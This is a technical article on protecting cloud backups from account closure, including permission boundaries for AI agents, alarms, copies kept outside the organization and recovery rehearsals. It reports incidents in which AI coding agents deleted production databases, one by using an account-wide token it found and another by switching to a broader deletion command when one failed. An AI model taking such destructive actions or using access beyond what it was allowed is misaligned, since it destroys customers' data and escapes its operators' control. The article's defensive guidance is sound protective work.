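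The same command would do more damage in an organization's management account. If the state file listed the company's accounts with `close_on_deletion` turned on, Terraform would try to close them, up to the AWS quota.

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS kept the database with Railway. The agent deleted a storage volume while trying to fix an unrelated problem.

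Abdelwahab explains that the agent found, on the user's computer, a Railway access token that gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. The request also deleted the records of the volume's backups, so the backups appeared to be gone. The newest backup PocketOS could find on its own was three months old.

Railway had been open about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee tells another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. But Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and it used them to recover all of PocketOS's data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours as well.

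*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one while changing its structure. The developer hosted the database with Supabase and had given the agent unrestricted permissions. Backups recovered only some of the data.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data from copies that their providers held and the customers' logins could not reach. The backups that the customers could manage themselves disappeared along with the data. This is a good argument for air-gapped vaults, which offer the same separation by design and without a wait for support staff. Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job that restores the latest one and runs a query on it. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

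No agent in these cases closed a cloud account or reached a locked vault in a separate account, and there appears to be no widely reported case of either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, so the public examples are probably a small sample. Companies also have little reason to publicize a closure they reversed within a few days.

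### A role for an agent that works across the organization

In the DataTalks.Club case, when one way of deleting resources failed, the agent used a broader one. Blocking a single command is therefore not enough, and permissions have to apply whichever tool the agent uses.

Suppose an agent's job is to keep an inventory of a company's AWS accounts, report on backup jobs and create accounts for new projects. A delegated administrator can do the reporting, so it belongs in a member account, where SCPs apply. Only the management account can create accounts, and SCPs have no effect there, so the limits have to be in the agent's role itself.

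AWS recommends a permissions boundary for this, which is a policy that a security team attaches to a role to limit what the role can do. AWS denies any request that the boundary doesn't allow, even if the role's own policy allows it. For this agent, the boundary could allow a short list of actions, such as reading account details and creating accounts, and explicitly deny the actions below. An explicit denial overrides any permission, so those actions would stay blocked even if someone later expanded the list of allowed actions.

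| Purpose of the denial | AWS actions to deny |
|---|---|
| Keep accounts open and in the organization | `organizations:CloseAccount`, `organizations:RemoveAccountFromOrganization` |
| Keep organization policies in place | `organizations:AttachPolicy`, `DetachPolicy`, `UpdatePolicy`, `DeletePolicy`, `DisablePolicyType`, `MoveAccount` |
| Keep backup settings in place | `backup:UpdateGlobalSettings`, `backup:UpdateRegionSettings` |
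| Stop the agent from delegating its work | `organizations:RegisterDelegatedAdministrator`, `organizations:PutResourcePolicy` |
| Keep the agent out of other accounts | `sts:AssumeRole` except for named roles, `sts:AssumeRoot`, and changes to stack sets or IAM Identity Center |
| Stop the agent from lifting its own limits | All IAM actions that change roles or policies, and `iam:PassRole` |

Denying `sts:AssumeRole` is easy to forget. A boundary limits only the role it is attached to, so without that denial the agent could switch to `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` in the backup account. `iam:PassRole` needs to be denied too, because it lets a user start a program that runs under a stronger role.

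The next table tries the role against the actions described in earlier sections.

| Attempt by the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Close the backup account with a command or a tool server | AWS denies it |
| Run `terraform destroy` on the organization's accounts under its own role | AWS denies the closures and removals |
| Detach the SCP that protects a governance lock | AWS denies it |
| Move the backup account to a unit without that SCP | AWS denies it |
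| Turn off cross-account backup | AWS denies it |
| Enter the central key account and delete the vault's key | AWS denies the entry |
| Delete its own boundary, or create a role without one | AWS denies it |
| Delete the backup account from a Terraform file that a pipeline applies | The pipeline closes the account if `close_on_deletion` is on |
| Use an engineer's administrator session on the same laptop | The command works |

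The last two attempts succeed because the agent acts through a different login. A company can deny the pipeline's role permission to close the backup account, so that Terraform reports an error and the account stays open. AWS also recommends separate roles for closing production and non-production accounts, and suggests allowing closure only for accounts that staff have already moved to a "Suspended" organizational unit. The second measure suits agents well because a person decides which accounts to move, and an agent without permission to move accounts can then safely close them.

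The engineer's session is harder to control because policies on the agent's role don't apply to it. The safest arrangement is to run agents on a separate machine, or at least in an environment without the engineer's credentials. Railway's token was similarly dangerous because its permissions covered the whole account and it was stored where an agent could read it.

On Azure, an agent should have neither the Global Administrator role nor ownership of the backup subscription. On Google Cloud, it should not have the Project Deleter role, the Project Lien Modifier role or any role that can change access policies.

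### Marking the calls that agents make

AWS adds a key called `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to requests that pass through its own MCP servers, so access policies can recognize some requests as coming from an agent. A company can use this key to deny `CloseAccount` to an agent that is using an engineer's login, while still letting the engineer close accounts. In the management account, the company has to put this denial in the policies on its engineers' roles.

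Coding agents can usually run shell commands, and a command sent that way goes straight to AWS without the label. AWS acknowledges this and tells customers to rely on narrow permissions and boundaries for such calls. Companies that run their own MCP servers get no automatic label, so they have to change the server to tag each session and then trust that nobody has altered the code.

According to AWS, denying earlier actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` no longer has any effect, so a company with such a policy may wrongly believe that it has shut agents out. AWS also classifies calls that arrive through its MCP servers as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns them on. An alarm based only on the default log could therefore miss an account closure that an agent requested this way.

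*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell an engineer's activity from an agent's in the logs when the agent runs on a laptop. Claude Code and similar tools leave session identifiers in the environment where they run commands. A company's login service can read these and pass them to AWS, which records them in CloudTrail. The method depends on agents not hiding their presence, which Steele considers a fair assumption for ordinary coding tools. It would help staff identify which agent session closed an account, but would not prevent the closure.

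In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) explains that AWS checks where a program is running before issuing it credentials, which last for 12 hours at most. Agents would no longer have to share a role, and stolen credentials would soon expire. But KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role allows. The preview has built-in support for agents running on three AWS services, so a coding agent on an engineer's laptop would still use whatever login it finds there.

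## Copies outside the organization, alarms and rehearsals

Narrow roles can keep an agent away from the backup account, but someone in every organization still has the authority to close it. A company can protect itself by keeping a copy where that person has no authority, and by setting up an alarm that reports a closure while there is still time to reverse it.

### Four places for a copy

| Where the copy is | Whose administrator can destroy it | What it may still share with production | Main costs |
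|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account, same organization | Production's organization-level administrator | Sign-in system, bill, email domain, support contract | Storage, and a copy job before each restore |
| Account in a second organization or tenant | The second organization's administrator | Cloud provider, and often staff, payment card and email domain | Another organization to run, and copying without backup jobs |
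| Another cloud provider | The administrator of the company's organization there | Often staff, sign-in system and email domain | Transfer fees, staff who know both clouds, and rebuilding systems during a restore |
| A specialist backup company's account | The backup company, and the customer's own administrator if the product allows it | Often sign-in system, and sometimes the same cloud underneath | Subscription, transfer fees, and restores that need the vendor's software |

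The second row covers a copy owned by an account in the other organization, not a vault in production's organization that an approval team can open from the other one.

A copy in another organization is separate only if the logins are separate too. Databarracks' *Why air-gapped recovery in the cloud needs genuine isolation* says the common failure is having the same people run both sides with the same credentials. Databarracks sells a service that avoids this, so it has an interest in making the claim, but the reasoning is sound.

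Shared payment is easier to overlook. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* describes how AWS suspended and then terminated the account of software engineer Boudih, apparently because of trouble with another party that was paying the bill. According to Windows Central's *AWS Data Crisis*, AWS told Boudih that it had terminated the resources because Boudih missed the deadline for an account check. AWS documents a 90-day period after closure, but Boudih never got past day 20. An AWS employee later helped recover the data. The case suggests that customers should not count on 90 days when AWS itself suspends an account. A recovery organization should have its own payment method.

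A copy with another cloud provider protects against mistakes by the first, such as the deletion at UniSuper. In 2026, the hosting company Railway had a major outage and blamed Google Cloud for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status" (Hale 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). A second Google Cloud organization might have stayed accessible, but a company cannot be sure that a provider would treat its two organizations as unrelated customers.

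When a specialist company holds the backups, its administrators could also lose the data. Rubrik, one such company, says that nobody can change or delete the immutable backups in its cloud vault. A buyer should ask whether that still holds after a missed payment or the end of the contract. The vendor can also go out of business. *Cloud storage is great until your vendor goes out of business* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a St. Louis public television station was suing a data center provider to get back a 70-year archive.

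Transfer fees depend heavily on whether each copy includes all the data or only the changes. Suppose a company has 20 terabytes of data, 200 gigabytes of which change each day, and its provider charges 9 cents per gigabyte leaving its network. The first copy costs $1,800, and sending only the changes costs about $540 a month. If the method can send only full copies, a nightly copy costs $54,000 a month. Bringing all 20 terabytes back over a connection of one gigabit per second would take almost two days, not counting the time to rebuild servers.

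### Getting data past the organization's boundary

AWS Backup's copy jobs stop at the edge of the organization, so a company needs another way to move data out.

The simplest method for files in S3 is replication, which copies each new file to a bucket in another account, even one in a different organization. Staff have to make separate copies of files that existed before they turned replication on. Replication also copies damaged versions of files. Databarracks describes the Codefinger attacks, in which intruders used legitimate AWS keys to re-encrypt victims' S3 files with a key that only the intruders held. The destination bucket therefore needs S3's own compliance-mode lock and versioning, which keeps the old copy when a new one overwrites it.

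Replication also does not provide a single recovery point. Because files arrive one at a time, staff who want to restore the whole bucket as it stood at noon on Tuesday have to work out which version of every file was current then. AWS suggests replication to a locked bucket only as an interim option for services that air-gapped vaults do not support, and warns customers not to treat such copies as tamper-proof storage.

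Disks can cross the boundary as shared snapshots. Production shares a snapshot and its encryption key with the recovery account, which makes its own copy under its own key. The recovery account then owns the copy, and production cannot delete it. The company does lose some things on the way:

- The disk needs a customer managed key, as it does for AWS's own cross-account copy jobs.
- The receiver cannot copy an encrypted server image directly. According to N2WS's *Message "Warning - Cross Account AMI backup is not supported"*, it has to copy the underlying snapshot and register a new image from it.
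- The receiver cannot copy Windows images or images from the AWS Marketplace that another account has shared.
- The copy has no retention period or lock until someone in the recovery account adds them.

Any SCP that stops intruders from sharing snapshots has to exempt the role that shares them for copying outside the organization, and anyone who steals that role's credentials can share snapshots with any account the exemption allows.

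A company can copy its databases out as exports, which are files that hold the contents of the tables. An export is the most portable of these methods because a database at another cloud provider can usually load it. However, each export is normally a full copy, which leads to the $54,000 bill above. An export captures one moment, so the company can't use it to restore to a chosen minute. Exports often leave out logins and server settings, and a large database can take many hours to load and index.

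A company can share an air-gapped vault with a recovery account in another organization, as AWS suggests for restore tests. Each week, the recovery account could restore the newest backup, test it, back up the restored database to its own locked vault and then delete the database. The test would then also produce a copy outside the organization, though only of the backups that staff chose to restore.

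Whichever method a company uses, it should limit what the login that sends backups can do. *Offline backups in an online world*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends allowing clients only to create new backups and refusing all connections when no backup is running. An intruder who steals a login restricted this way can add unwanted files but cannot overwrite the old ones.

### Which events should raise an alarm

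NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* says that delayed deletion works only if it comes with an alert that the owner is confident will arrive even when the company's own infrastructure is compromised.

On AWS, these are the main events to watch:

| What has happened | CloudTrail event | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Someone closed the backup account | `CloseAccount`, then `CloseAccountResult` | Management account |
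| The management account removed it | `RemoveAccountFromOrganization` | Management account |
| The account left by itself | `LeaveOrganization` | Backup account |
| The account has left, by any route | `AccountDepartedOrganization` | Management account |
| Someone weakened or removed an SCP | `UpdatePolicy`, `DetachPolicy`, `DisablePolicyType`, `MoveAccount` | The account that made the change |
| Someone switched off cross-account backup | `UpdateGlobalSettings` | Management account |
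| Someone disabled or scheduled deletion of a key | `DisableKey`, `ScheduleKeyDeletion` | Key's account |

The third column matters because, according to AWS, CloudTrail records an event in the account that took the action. A rule in the management account could therefore miss a member account that left by itself. In May 2026, AWS (2026) addressed this by adding the `AccountDepartedOrganization` event, which gives the method of departure as Left, Removed or Cleaned. This event cannot replace an alarm on `CloseAccount`, because a closed account triggers it only after the 90 days.

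A company needs to check ready-made alarm rules before relying on them. Tenable's *4.15 Ensure AWS Organizations changes are monitored* gives a filter that covers account removals, departures and moves, as well as policy changes. It lists only AWS Organizations events, so the backup and encryption key events need separate rules.

Elastic's *AWS Account Closed* rule runs every five minutes and detects closures made from either the management account or the closed account itself. Elastic rates the alert as medium severity, although it describes any unauthorized closure as a critical incident in the rule's instructions. A team that wakes people only for critical alerts should raise the rating for its backup account. The rule matches only successful closures, but the NCSC recommends alerts for failed attempts too. An attempt blocked by a policy may be a company's earliest warning.

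The equivalent events elsewhere are elevated access and a cancelled subscription on Azure, and a removed lien or a project shutdown on Google Cloud.

### Getting the alarm to someone outside

Milner-Watts, Bhadra and Yadav, in *Set up alerts for programmatic account closures in AWS Organizations*, describe a simple alarm for commands that close an account or remove it from the organization. A rule in the management account detects either command and starts a small program that sends an email and, optionally, a Slack message. The rule has to run in the US East (N. Virginia) Region, where AWS processes both commands.

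The design works better against accidents than attacks, because people with access to the management account may also be able to disable the alerts. Milner-Watts and colleagues warn of this and suggest protecting the alerts with a permissions boundary, but a full administrator could still remove the boundary. Their test procedure sends a sample event, which checks that the email arrives but not that a real account closure triggers the rule. Closing an empty test account would check both.

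AWS's own warnings are no safer. According to AWS's *Updating the root user email address for a member account*, the management account can change a member account's root email address without signing in to that account. It can also set the accounts' alternate contacts centrally. An intruder in the management account could redirect both before closing the backup account, and AWS's confirmation email would go to the intruder. These powers end at the organization's boundary. According to AWS's *Update the root user email address*, the command that changes the address cannot reach an account in a different organization.

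Alarms should therefore go to people whose mailboxes, phones and chat logins do not depend on production. The company can, for example, forward the events to an account in the recovery organization and send the alarms from there. An intruder could still turn off the forwarding first, so the company also needs an alarm that goes off when expected information stops arriving.

If an air-gapped vault is shared with a recovery account, a program in that account can list the vault's backups every morning. It should alert staff if the list fails to load or the newest backup is more than a day old. Closing the backup account, ending the sharing or stopping the backups would all trigger an alert, and nobody in the production organization could turn the program off. The program must also send a daily message when all is well, or staff will not notice when it breaks.

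### A closure noticed on day 5, day 35 or day 95

Suppose someone closes the account, subscription or project that holds the backups on day 0, and all the alarms fail.

| Noticed on | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 85 days left | At least 25 days before deletion may start | 25 days left to restore the project |
| Day 35 | 55 days left | Deletion may have started 5 days ago | Project deleted 5 days ago |
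| Day 95 | Deleted 5 days ago | Deleted 5 days ago | Project deleted 65 days ago |

On day 5, a company on any of the three clouds can probably get everything back. An AWS customer has 25 days to pay any outstanding balance. If the root user's email uses a domain registered in the closed account, that address may have just stopped working, so staff should contact AWS the same day.

On day 35 the backups on AWS are still intact, but recovery is harder because the payment deadline passed five days earlier, and a company that owes money may be unable to reopen the account. An approval team could still give a recovery account access to an air-gapped vault, and that account would then have 55 days to copy the backups it needs. A company with a standard vault and an unpaid bill could only appeal to AWS Support.

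On day 95, only copies outside the closed account are left, and they are useful only if they were kept long enough. If the outside copies also stopped on day 0 and the company kept each for 35 days, the last one expired about two months before anyone looked. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number, so that an intruder cannot push out good backups by creating many bad ones. But keeping a fixed number would have preserved copies through this interruption. The NCSC's example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year deals with both problems, since several monthly copies would remain on day 95.

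### Rehearsing the loss of the management account

AWS advises customers with an approval team to test it before an emergency. Staff request access from a different account, wait for the approvers and restore a backup. This tests access to the vault, but the company still has its management account and all its usual tools during the test.

A harder rehearsal takes them away. The organizer announces that an intruder controls the management account and has closed the backup account, and forbids staff to use production logins, company email or the usual sign-in system. Nobody closes anything real. Staff then have to:

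1. Find the vault's identifier, the approvers' phone numbers and the recovery account's credentials without opening a production system.
2. Request access to the vault and get the approvers to vote.
3. Choose a backup from before the intrusion and check that it is clean.
4. Rebuild servers and networks, restore the data into them, and issue new passwords and keys.
5. Send test traffic to the rebuilt system.
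6. Draft the request to reopen the closed account, with the proof of ownership that AWS would need.

AWS's reference design from May 2026, revised in October as *Cyber recovery on AWS*, covers steps 3 to 5 in detail. Staff first look for the earliest sign of the intruder, because later backups may contain the same problem. They test the newest backup from before that date and, if it fails, try the one before it. A malware scan is not enough, because an intruder may have altered data or settings in ways that look normal. AWS therefore adds database consistency checks and comparisons with known good settings.

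To save time, other staff rebuild the infrastructure from code while they wait for someone to approve a backup, but nobody restores data before then. AWS rebuilds settings from code, restores only data from backups, and replaces every credential the intruder might have seen.

Because this design uses a single organization, a rehearsal that removes the management account should expose the design's unstated assumptions. The search for the intruder's first action uses logs that may be in the lost organization. The infrastructure code may be in a repository that staff open with their production login. AWS moves users to the rebuilt system by changing domain name records, which staff cannot do if the domain is managed in a lost account. The logs, code and domain records each need a copy outside the organization or a second way to reach them from outside.

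No company appears to have published the results of a rehearsal this severe, so the evidence on what goes wrong comes mostly from vendors. Databarracks says, without giving figures, that many organizations still take far longer than expected to recover from ransomware because they tested too little, and that an annual test is inadequate. AWS recommends regularly testing the full workflow but does not say how often. A reasonable schedule might be a small restore every month and the full rehearsal once or twice a year, with staff recording how long each step takes.

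### The case against a second organization

AWS gives differing advice on how many organizations to use. The AWS Backup documentation recommends two or more for multi-party approval. But AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* recommends managing all accounts in a single organization, and its *Multiple organizations* says most customers are best served by one for production and one for testing. The latter lists several exceptions, including acquisitions, separate billing and classified government data, but not backup recovery.

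Its main objection is the work of keeping central standards the same in every organization. Someone has to repeat each change to policies, logging and security tools, and eventually someone forgets. This is dangerous in a recovery organization because nobody notices the missed change until a restore fails. For example, production might start using a new type of database while the recovery account still lacks the role needed to restore it.

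Wittig (2020), in *AWS Account Structure*, disagrees, arguing that if a company uses a single organization, one person could in theory delete all of its data, "including the backups". He recommends splitting accounts among organizations of 10 to 50 accounts each. He admits that this adds work but expects the benefits to outweigh it. Few companies need to go that far to protect backups. AWS objects mainly to spreading production systems over several organizations, and a recovery organization with two or three accounts has much less to keep consistent.

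The credentials are a more serious problem because people may not use them for a year. In that time, the two employees who hold them can leave, the payment card can expire, and a phone company can reassign an unused number. AWS recommends using a dedicated phone and SIM card, storing them apart from the other credentials, and making sure that whoever pays the phone bill knows why the unused number must stay active. A company that loses the number may have to ask AWS Support to restore access to the recovery organization.

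A second organization is also another place to steal data from. If it holds full copies, a thief who takes over its little-watched management account gets all the data without touching production, so the second organization needs its own alarms.

For a company with three administrators, a second organization may not be worth running, since the same three people would control both. The company might do better with locked storage at another provider, a production login that can only add files, and a root password kept in a safe. A larger company can keep its recovery organization small, with an empty management account, one recovery account, and different people in charge. The monthly test restore would keep the credentials, phone, and payment card in use.
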